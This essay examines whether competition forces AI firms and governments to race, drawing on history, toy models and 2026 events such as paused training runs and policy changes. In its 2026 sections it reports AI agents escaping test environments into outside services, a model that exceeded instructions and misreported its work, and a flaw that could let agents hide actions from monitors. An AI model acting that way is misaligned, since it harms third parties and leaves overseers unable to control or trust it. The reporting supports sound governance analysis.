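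The pressure also depends on how strong the competition is. Dafoe says that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, though governments still fear falling behind a rival and act on that fear. Even under pressure, a country can keep a less efficient technology for a long time. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on Britain's small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government and survived for decades until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the national grid.

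These limits make the theory hard to apply to AI. A claim about which societies survive over centuries can be true without helping us much to predict what a few companies will do in the next five years. And if one of those companies makes an irreversible mistake, competition that would eventually have favoured a better design will not undo it.

### Two centuries of borrowed technology

*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, provides the best statistical evidence that competition pushes different states the same way. They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country, they calculated the yearly growth in each technology's use per person. They stopped counting a technology once it was outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams because it had telephones did not appear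 to be falling behind.

They then measured how concentrated power was among states. Each state's share of power, π, is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With n states, the index of concentration is:

S = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Milner and Solstad use a measure of how concentrated power is among states. It is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if a single state has all the power. They argue that competition is stronger when the value is low. When a few states are far ahead, the rest have less reason to spend money on catching up, and disputes are less common.

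States adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the higher rate, use doubles in about 12 years rather than about 16.

The relationship held for major and minor powers, and for countries inside and outside Europe. Finding the same tendency in such different states is a fair substitute for rerunning history with a different government in charge of the same country, which no historian can do. The relationship also became about 20 percent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. We should expect this if fear of other states partly explains the relationship.

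The evidence is weaker than 82,567 observations would normally provide, because the index is the same for every country in a given year and so has only about 188 separate readings. When Milner and Solstad compared these readings with the average speed of adoption worldwide, the index alone accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. The estimated effect shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy. They found that past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but not the reverse. That makes it less likely that adoption was changing the index, though some third factor could have affected both.

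Their mathematical model of a government's decision also leaves room for politics. The government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from s = 0 (obstruct it) to s = 1 (support it fully). Firms that use the old technology lobby against the new one and consumers lobby for it. Its best choice is the value of s that maximises:

3V(s, τ) + f(s) + c(s)

V is how well the country can expect to do in disputes with other states. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all care about defence. As s rises, the firms' other interests, f, suffer and the consumers', c, benefit. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, is the probability of a dispute divided by a measure of how unequal states are in strength. Supporting the technology makes the country stronger, and extra strength is worth more when τ is high, so a rise in τ raises the best s. But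 s stays below 1 as long as both groups offer the government something for its support, so competition shifts the compromise between them but doesn't determine it.

Sweden's railways illustrate both the pressure and the compromise. For more than 25 years, its parliament debated and rejected state funding for them. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Parliament met in November 1853, a month after the Crimean War broke out, and soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, defended the spending by comparing railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, the government was spending nearly 15 percent of its revenue on railways. War abroad probably did change the decision, but only after a long delay during which Sweden's neighbours were already using them.

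The study is about adopting technology, mostly from abroad, rather than inventing it. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the invention of the 20 technologies. Their results are therefore better evidence that a threatened state will adopt AI that its rivals already have than that some state was bound to build it. The results also don't show whether a threatened state will adopt technology safely, since a country can lay railway track quickly with or without proper signals.

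### Did inventors have to arrive at the same things?

If only a few technologies work well enough to survive competition, societies that had no contact with one another should have ended up with similar ones. In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. But they looked only for such cases, so their list doesn't show how common independent invention is. Many of the inventors had also read the same books, so they were not working in isolation. Farming is better evidence, because people took it up independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, with different crops.

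Complex societies also differed in whether they used writing. The Inca governed millions of people without it and kept their accounts on knotted cords. *No True Scotland*, an essay in the newsletter Critical Maas, mentions Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society in North America that also had no writing.

Whether these societies converged depends on how closely we compare them. A large state needs some way to keep accounts, but it does not need an alphabet. The same ambiguity can make a claim about AI sound stronger than it is. It may well be that any company in a certain position would sell AI agents, but that some would test them first.

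A determinist could object that premodern cases are irrelevant because industrial capitalism later put every society under much stronger pressure. For this reason, the economist Robert Heilbroner thought that technology's path was easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. *No True Scotland* replies that scholars still disagree about whether cheap coal, a large population, the printing press or a culture of improvement made the industrial revolution possible. Until they agree, nobody can say which earlier technologies were steps towards it and which were dead ends. The essay adds that when inventions arrive slowly, it is easier to see what each one does.

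Those are good reasons to count the old cases as evidence, but they do not refute Dafoe, because he would expect more variety where societies had little contact with strong rivals. He would have more trouble explaining another of the essay's examples, peoples without a central government who lived beside empires and sometimes outlasted them.

Much of the evidence has also disappeared. In the second century, the Kushan built a wooden tower near modern Peshawar that may have been more than 400 feet tall. Lightning repeatedly set it on fire, and eventually nothing remained. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes the historian Thomas Misa on a similar problem with more recent technology. He observes that we see the results of past decisions but seldom the alternatives, and so wrongly assume there were none. If the surviving technologies look alike,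 that may be because the others failed or nobody recorded them.

### A market with cautious and incautious firms

A simple model shows how competition could have the effect that defenders describe, and what could stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious firms hold 80 percent of a market. They test every product before release, and their sales grow 1.5-fold each year. Incautious firms hold the other 20 percent and double their sales each year. After t years, the cautious firms' share of the market is:

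0.8 × 1.5ᵗ / (0.8 × 1.5ᵗ + 0.2 × 2ᵗ)

It falls to about 49 percent after five years and 18 percent after ten. This happens even if no manager becomes less careful, and it doesn't matter who runs the cautious firms as long as the firms keep testing and growing at the same rate. If managers stop testing in order to keep their customers, caution disappears even faster.

But over those ten years the cautious firms' sales have grown almost 58-fold. They have lost most of the market without going bankrupt. When Hendrycks writes that companies which resist "will simply be outcompeted", he could mean that they close or only that they grow more slowly than their rivals. Managers can choose slower growth if their investors accept it, but they may not have that option in an industry where the leader takes nearly all the profit.

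Now suppose a government makes every firm carry out the tests. If they all then grow 1.5-fold a year, the cautious firms' share stays at 80 percent. Weaker measures, such as fines or lawsuits, can slow the incautious firms down. The cautious firms' share then falls more slowly, or rises if the incautious firms end up growing more slowly than the cautious ones.

| Yearly growth of incautious firms | Cautious share after 5 years | Cautious share after 10 years |
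|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 49% | 18% |
| 1.8-fold | 62% | 39% |
| 1.6-fold | 74% | 68% |
| 1.5-fold | 80% | 80% |
| 1.4-fold | 85% | 89% |

So every firm can face the same real pressure, but its strength depends on the rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a similar conclusion from the Uber crash. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for all firms at once. The usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Changing incentives between countries is harder because no authority has power over all of them.

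### Cowen's demand for a model

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had not built a model of this kind. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He gave Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom as above 80 percent and asked why he had reached such an extreme conclusion without a model. Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions that he considered elementary but found almost nowhere in the paper.

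One assumption is that, at least for a while, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He allowed that some people might choose ruthless ones, but said that he does not look for ruthless employees himself. To add this assumption to the market model, suppose that incautious firms' products sometimes fail and that some customers leave as a result. If these firms lose a tenth of their sales each year this way, their growth falls from 2-fold to 1.8-fold, and the cautious firms have 39 percent of the market after ten years instead of 18 percent. If they lose a quarter, the two groups grow equally fast. If they lose more than that, the cautious firms grow faster.

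The disagreement between Cowen and Hendrycks is then partly empirical, about how much business a careless developer loses when its products misbehave. The loss will vary, because customers may keep an agent that makes them money by cheating somebody else.

Cowen's other assumption is that people can use contracts to make AI systems serve them, as they do with one another. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest a principal–agent problem. Suppose the owner of a chain of cafés cannot watch every manager. She can charge a manager a fixed fee to run one café and let the manager keep the remaining profit. A manager who does not mind risk has every reason to run it well. One who dislikes risk will want a steady salary instead, and may not work as hard. Cowen suggested that risk-neutral AI systems might do just what people want under such contracts, and that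 people would stop investing in systems that did no work at all.

This is less convincing, because the café manager works hard for the money, and nobody knows what an AI agent would want. A contract that pays for results also gives an agent a reason to fake them. But ordinary contracts between companies could help. A bank that buys an AI agent can insist that the developer pay for any damage the agent does, which would slow the growth of careless developers as a fine would.

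Cowen was right to ask for a model, because the Price equation alone cannot show that ruthlessness will win. But a model would not have settled whether it will, because the result would depend on growth rates that nobody has measured. A model would mainly have helped Hendrycks and his critics see which numbers to look for.

### When there are only a few firms

Each firm in the market model is too small to affect the others. That describes the leading AI developers poorly, since a handful of companies hold most of the market.

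Suppose that 80 percent of the people who might run an AI company would hold back a dangerous system if all the other companies did too, and that chance decides who gets the jobs. With 30 companies, the probability that all the heads are willing is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800, and replacing one of them would almost never make a difference. With three companies, the probability is 0.8³, or 51 percent, and if they fail to agree, the most likely reason is that only one person refused. The substitution test then often gives the opposite result, because replacing that person would change the outcome.

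Milner and Solstad argue that when power is concentrated, the leading states find it easier to restrict a technology together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology during the Cold War. Three AI companies that hold back could still lose to a fourth, but the further ahead they are, the longer that would take.

A company with a lead is in a different position from its rivals, even if they all sell to the same customers. Suppose that testing a new system properly takes six months. A company that is a year ahead can do the tests and still release first. One that is only two months ahead would release four months behind its rival if it did the tests. Only the second company can reasonably say that any firm in its position would feel pressed to skip them. In practice a company may not know how long its lead is, and if it overestimates its rivals, as the Americans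 did with Soviet missiles, it will feel more pressure than its actual lead justifies.

The leading companies also create much of the pressure they are under. If one of them releases a system early, the others have to decide whether to follow. Those that follow can cite the early release as their reason, but the company that moved first has to give a different one. After several rounds, each company may be responding to what the others did last, and all of them may feel trapped in a situation their own decisions created.

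Dafoe doesn't treat the heads of AI companies as interchangeable. He told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of particular people. This was one of his reasons for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, whose concern for safety he admires. His praise is weak evidence that they deserve it, because he works for them. But his decision to join is consistent with his theory, in which competition eventually limits the available choices and individuals have more influence before it does. Anyone who cites the theory to show that today's AI companies have no choice goes further than Dafoe does.

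States are under a pressure that is harder to remove, since no government can make them all follow the same rule. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machines' speed put it at a disadvantage. If every major power followed that policy and could see the others following it, none would have a reason to start. But each would have to prepare in case another started, and the others could mistake its preparations for a start. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention a common interpretation of the First World War in which Europe's railway timetables pushed states to mobilise their armies early, because a state that waited risked being too late. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

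### When "anyone would have done it" is true

The claim is most believable from a small firm in a crowded market where careless rivals grow faster, customers do not mind, and no rule binds everyone. It is also believable from a weak state whose hostile neighbour already has the weapon in question. The leader of an industry with only a handful of companies has to offer more evidence, especially if it has time to spare and its own releases set the pace for the others.

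The best evidence that any firm would be pushed the same way would be a comparable firm that refused to go along and lost its position. If such a firm refused and did well, the claim is false. If it refused and grew more slowly, the claim depends on how much growth a firm can give up and still keep its position. If no firm has ever refused, the claim is a forecast. It may be a good one, but it isn't proved by every firm doing the same thing, since they may all have wanted to do it anyway.

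The claim can also stop being true. In 1980 DuPont could fairly have said that any producer in its place would keep making CFCs, but it could no longer say so once the major producing countries had agreed to cut production together.

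## How much choice have AI firms and governments had since 2025?

Several leading AI companies held back a model or a training run in 2026, which gives some evidence of what happens to firms that do so. If competitive pressure were strong, companies would hold back rarely and briefly, mostly when forced to, and would lose customers, staff or investors when they did. If companies had wide discretion, some would give up time or money for safety without losing their competitive position, and companies in similar circumstances would make different choices.

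A two-week pause fits both descriptions. To tell which one applies, we need to know what the company stopped, what it kept doing and what happened just before the pause.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

The best evidence of pressure is a change of policy. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. If pressure is strong, a company is likely to drop such a promise once keeping it looks like a competitive disadvantage, whereas a company with wide discretion is likely to keep it or change it for reasons unrelated to its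 rivals.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

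That is close to Hendrycks's claim that those who resist will be outcompeted. But Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". No careless rival had overtaken it during a pause, so it was acting on a forecast. Dafoe's theory allows for this, since managers who foresee a defeat can change course before it happens. However, a company that wrongly expects to be overtaken behaves the same way as one that is right.

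*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the change besides competition. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A company without rivals would have had a weaker incentive of the same kind, because pauses cost money even without competition.

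Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change and took "significant responsibility for this change". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise. Someone else in Karnofsky's job would have faced the same competitors but might have fixed the policy and kept the promise.

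Anthropic did retain some promises to delay, conditional on what its competitors are doing. These apply to "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
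| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak protections is level or close behind | No promise to delay |

Anthropic considers the situation in the last row likely. The policy is stricter for a company with a long lead than for one with a short lead, but it gives no number for a "significant" lead, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself. As a check on this, if the company justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors, and its board must approve the decision. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July and still included an appendix on competitors.

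That month 1,171 employees of AI companies applied the same reasoning to the whole industry in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

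The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure. But the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who help decide how fast their companies move and therefore how much pressure they put on the others. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved, so he evidently thought they had some room to act.

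### OpenAI's two pauses

Within weeks of the letter, OpenAI slowed down on its own. In July its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

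After its software broke into another company, OpenAI stopped training instead of repairing the test environment and carrying on, which suggests that competition had left it some choice. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, though it gave no total. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because its victims could sue, its customers could leave, and its agents could do it again. The halt therefore does not show that OpenAI would stop training to prevent a first incident.

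Besides the break-in, OpenAI justified the pause by citing early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own risk rules. This makes the pause slightly better evidence that OpenAI had a choice, because a company can ignore an internal test result more easily than a break-in that everyone knows about.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models may be more informative than the pause. The company now runs automated monitors on its most capable models when they use tools in training and testing, and it estimates that the monitors need about 20 percent as much computing power as the models themselves. A rival with the same chips and no monitors could therefore do about 20 percent more of this work. This disadvantage lasts as long as OpenAI keeps the monitors on, whereas a pause is temporary. If competition is as harsh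 as Hendrycks suggests, OpenAI should be tempted to cut back the monitoring, and an outsider would have trouble noticing.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a review of OpenAI's internal systems by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

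The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, barred them from the internet, had teams of agents look for other ways out, and closed the ones they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

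Customers may hardly have noticed the pause. OpenAI's website lists three launches during it: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra, at a fifth of the price. So it interrupted work whose benefits were months away but kept selling models, as we should expect from a company that can choose to be careful but feels pressure from close rivals.

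### A model that OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that in tests the model could go beyond its users' instructions and give inaccurate accounts of what it had done. A company under strong competitive pressure would be expected to release a finished model anyway, for fear of losing customers to a rival. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is instead consistent with companies having wide discretion.

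But the faults would also have annoyed customers, which is the kind of pressure Cowen had in mind. A firm that uses an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to email suppliers too, or to report that it has checked invoices it never opened. OpenAI had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to cancel the model, and it is unclear from this case which mattered more. A company's decision to withhold a model that its users loved and that mainly endangered other people would be better evidence of discretion.

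The cancellation also caused only a short delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have appeared.

### Anthropic delays its next model

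Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it wrote in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures raise the same doubt as OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic was responding to incidents it had already had to admit.

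Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain in that way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

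Anthropic also began to limit how quickly its models can help build their successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the announcement at length, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on later models, except for safety work. It has also paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse.

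Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". He estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic led the next American company by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a six- to twelve-month lead over China. OpenAI's 11 days in September would be about an eighth of a three-month lead. These figures overstate the loss because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue in the meantime, which Amodei says will make up for some of the delay but not all of it.

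The delay is the best evidence of discretion in 2026, but it depends heavily on Anthropic's own account. Large projects often run late, and a company that was not ready in November would look better if it called the delay a safety measure. Anthropic says it has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. A company would be less likely to move so many people just to disguise a late project, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the moves happened.

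Amodei may have been under a different kind of pressure, from his own employees. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an article from the news site Axios, says that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. AI companies compete for skilled staff as well as customers, so worried employees can push managers towards caution.

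Anthropic also had enough money to wait. On 19 November it had listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first sale of shares. A start-up that needs to impress investors before its money runs out may not be able to wait six weeks. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sell if they think it is falling behind.

How much a pause should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that a company has wide discretion or is under strong pressure. They estimate that the company would pause for two weeks after a hacking scandal with probability 0.8 if it had wide discretion and 0.5 if it were under strong pressure. After seeing such a pause, they should put the probability of wide discretion at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. This is only a modest increase from 50 percent because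 the scandal makes a pause unsurprising under either view.

If they put the probability of a six-week delay without any incident at 0.4 under wide discretion and 0.1 under strong pressure, such a delay would raise the probability of wide discretion to 80 percent. But if they suspect that companies present ordinary delays as safety measures, they should raise both estimates, perhaps to 0.5 and 0.3. The result is then about 62 percent again. These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning Anthropic's delay is much better evidence of wide discretion than OpenAI's August pause only for someone who largely believes Amodei's explanation.

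### Doing it and promising it

In February Anthropic wrote that it could not promise to hold back without a significant lead. In November it held back, even though Amodei described the leads of American laboratories over one another as a few months at most. The two positions can be consistent, because a company may be able to hold back once without losing much ground, yet not dare to promise to do so every time while its competitors carry on.

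Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants a law to impose similar limits on every frontier developer, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop the next one. Leading AI companies therefore seem to have enough discretion to delay something occasionally, but their conduct suggests that they think they have too little to make binding commitments.

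They may still be wrong about the second part. For more than two years, Anthropic's policy had included a promise to pause, and this had not ruined the company. But Anthropic had never had to stop training because of that promise, so we can learn little from those years about how much keeping it would have hurt the company.

### Did the companies that held back lose ground?

OpenAI kept its position as a leading developer. It said that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. In September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. By mid-November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which may have been less than it hoped for but was still almost 50% more than in March.

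Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that OpenAI was postponing its stock market listing while it continued its safety work, and Anthropic then listed first. Listing later may also have hurt OpenAI if investors have limited money for AI companies. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, and one that prefers to wait has an incentive to cite safety.

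These results count against any claim that a leading AI company will be ruined if it stops for two weeks, but they don't show that it could stop for six months. Anthropic was pausing some of its own training at around the same time that OpenAI held back in the summer, and a company loses less by pausing when a main rival is also busy with repairs. Nobody can yet know how much Anthropic will lose from its longer delay, since pretraining is not due to start until January 2027.

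### Agreement among rivals

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

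If the companies are in a stag hunt, such statements could help by giving each one more reason to expect restraint from the others. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that intends to race also gains by persuading its rivals to hold back, so it would say much the same, and the statements alone don't show which game the companies are playing. Evaluators inside each company could help, because they might see whether that company was keeping its word.

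Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join in. ETV Bharat reported that month that he had implied no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, and had said that Meta itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns. In other words, he wanted each company to decide for itself. Meta's competitive position could explain his view as well as his own opinions could. The company has been trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind has less reason to want everyone to slow down. His disagreement with other executives therefore may not show that their views are independent of the pressure they face.

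Google makes a better comparison because it is among the leaders and could fund a delay from its large advertising profits. If money gives a company discretion, Google should have more discretion than Anthropic. Yet Freedom Bunker, a partisan site and a poor authority, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have judged its models safe enough, or it may simply have wanted the customers. Either way, if the report is right, Google was releasing new models in the weeks when Anthropic was postponing its own, so two leading companies in the same market made different choices.

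On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, leaders of two rival companies also called for controls on AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's account of the day mentions no similar delay by OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

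Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to rejecting determinism. He writes that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to its developers and the societies that regulate it, and criticises those who talk as if building it were like rolling dice. But he also holds that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first. So he thinks that companies can choose how to build AI, but that somebody will build it regardless. His company builds AI, so this view serves his interests, though it may still be correct.

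The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure that Anthropic should get credit for resisting the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing too, which gives others a reason to race. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. It is therefore risky to infer from any single decision how much freedom Anthropic has.

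Amodei replies that a company can also push its rivals to behave better. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. If this is true, competition for staff sometimes favours careful companies, the opposite of what Hendrycks expects. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

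### Washington's choice

A government can impose the same limits on every company in its jurisdiction, so it probably has more choice than any one of them, at least until foreign competitors catch up. If competitive pressure between states is strong, governments with leading AI industries will likely refuse to slow down whatever their politics, whereas if it is weak, their decisions will likely depend more on who is in office and what they believe.

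The US government has refused so far. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. The same day, President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

Domestic competition cannot explain this refusal, because several of the companies a law would restrain were asking for one. Amodei wrote that the only way to ensure everyone complied was "to mandate it in law". The remaining explanation is competition with China, which the White House takes seriously. Huamani and Chan list the White House's wish to keep the American lead among the obstacles to a slowdown.

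Whether the American lead is large enough to allow for waiting depends on how often companies would have to wait. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between about a sixth and a half of the lead, which Amodei estimates at six to twelve months. But his proposed wait would apply to each large advance. If there were two a year, and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, American companies would lose 120 to 180 days every year. The lead would be gone in about one to three years unless Chinese developers slowed down too. This calculation is pessimistic because companies would continue other research during each wait. It still suggests that the United States could safely begin such a policy alone but might not be able to continue it for long without China.

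The government also has objections unrelated to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, because he wants the law to cover only companies at the frontier. But Sacks has a point about motives. Rules that make it expensive to reach the frontier protect the companies already there, so a company that asks for regulation may benefit from it.

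These are political judgements, and other officials in the same position could have made different ones. The refusal to legislate is therefore poor evidence that any American government would have had to refuse.

### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Union appears to have given way too, despite its stronger tradition of regulating technology. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of these rules had been due to apply from August 2026. Two very different governments relaxed their demands in the same year, which suggests a common pressure.

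The EU's decision only weakly resembles US policy, because the EU delayed its rules while the United States declined to make any. The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready, and the legislation that delayed the rules also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Most importantly, the postponed duties for high-risk AI mainly concern its use in areas such as employment and credit, so the delay does little to change how fast OpenAI or Google trains its next model.

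In Britain, Burnham has called for a global pact. His government can show good intentions this way while giving up less than Trump's would, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American or Chinese. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company.

The United States and China have the most to give up, and each is the main source of pressure on the other. According to Axios, they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. They probably would not have agreed even to this if rivalry left them no discretion. But talking commits neither side to much, and a warning about an accident does not slow down the side that receives it. The two governments could negotiate limits on training the most powerful models, much as the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, and use inspections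 to check compliance. The September agreement included neither limits nor inspections.

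## Does competitive pressure excuse those who give way to it?

AI companies and governments had some room to hold back in 2026, but the pressure on them was real. Suppose a company skips a safety test because a rival is about to overtake it, and its product then injures someone. Even if the rivalry fully explains the decision, that alone doesn't clear the company of blame. A gambler's debts may fully explain why he robbed a shop, but no court would acquit him because of them. To escape blame, the company needs either a justification, which is a reason why skipping the test was right, or an excuse, which is a reason why the company deserves little or no blame even though skipping the test was wrong.

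### Three answers to an accusation

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, adds denial of responsibility to justification and excuse. Asked why he hit someone, a man might justify it by saying that he had to protect himself. He might excuse it by saying that the other man had provoked him all afternoon until he lost his temper. Or he might deny that he was responsible for his actions at all, by saying that a new medicine had left him with no idea what he was doing.

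A company's managers could say that testing would have handed the market to a more reckless competitor, that most people would have given in to such pressure, or that the market made the decision for them. The last answer is the least believable, though evolutionary language makes it tempting, because managers who compare their options and pick one are not like a man in a drugged stupor. Gardner also observes that people who offer a justification or an excuse are defending their own reasonableness, while people who deny responsibility are not. A chief executive who denies responsibility for the company's failures by blaming the market can hardly take credit for its successes.

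Drago complains that people who believe technology is beyond human control use the belief to hold themselves "blameless". Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that people can affect only the timing of full automation, they chose to speed it up, so they are responsible for the timing.

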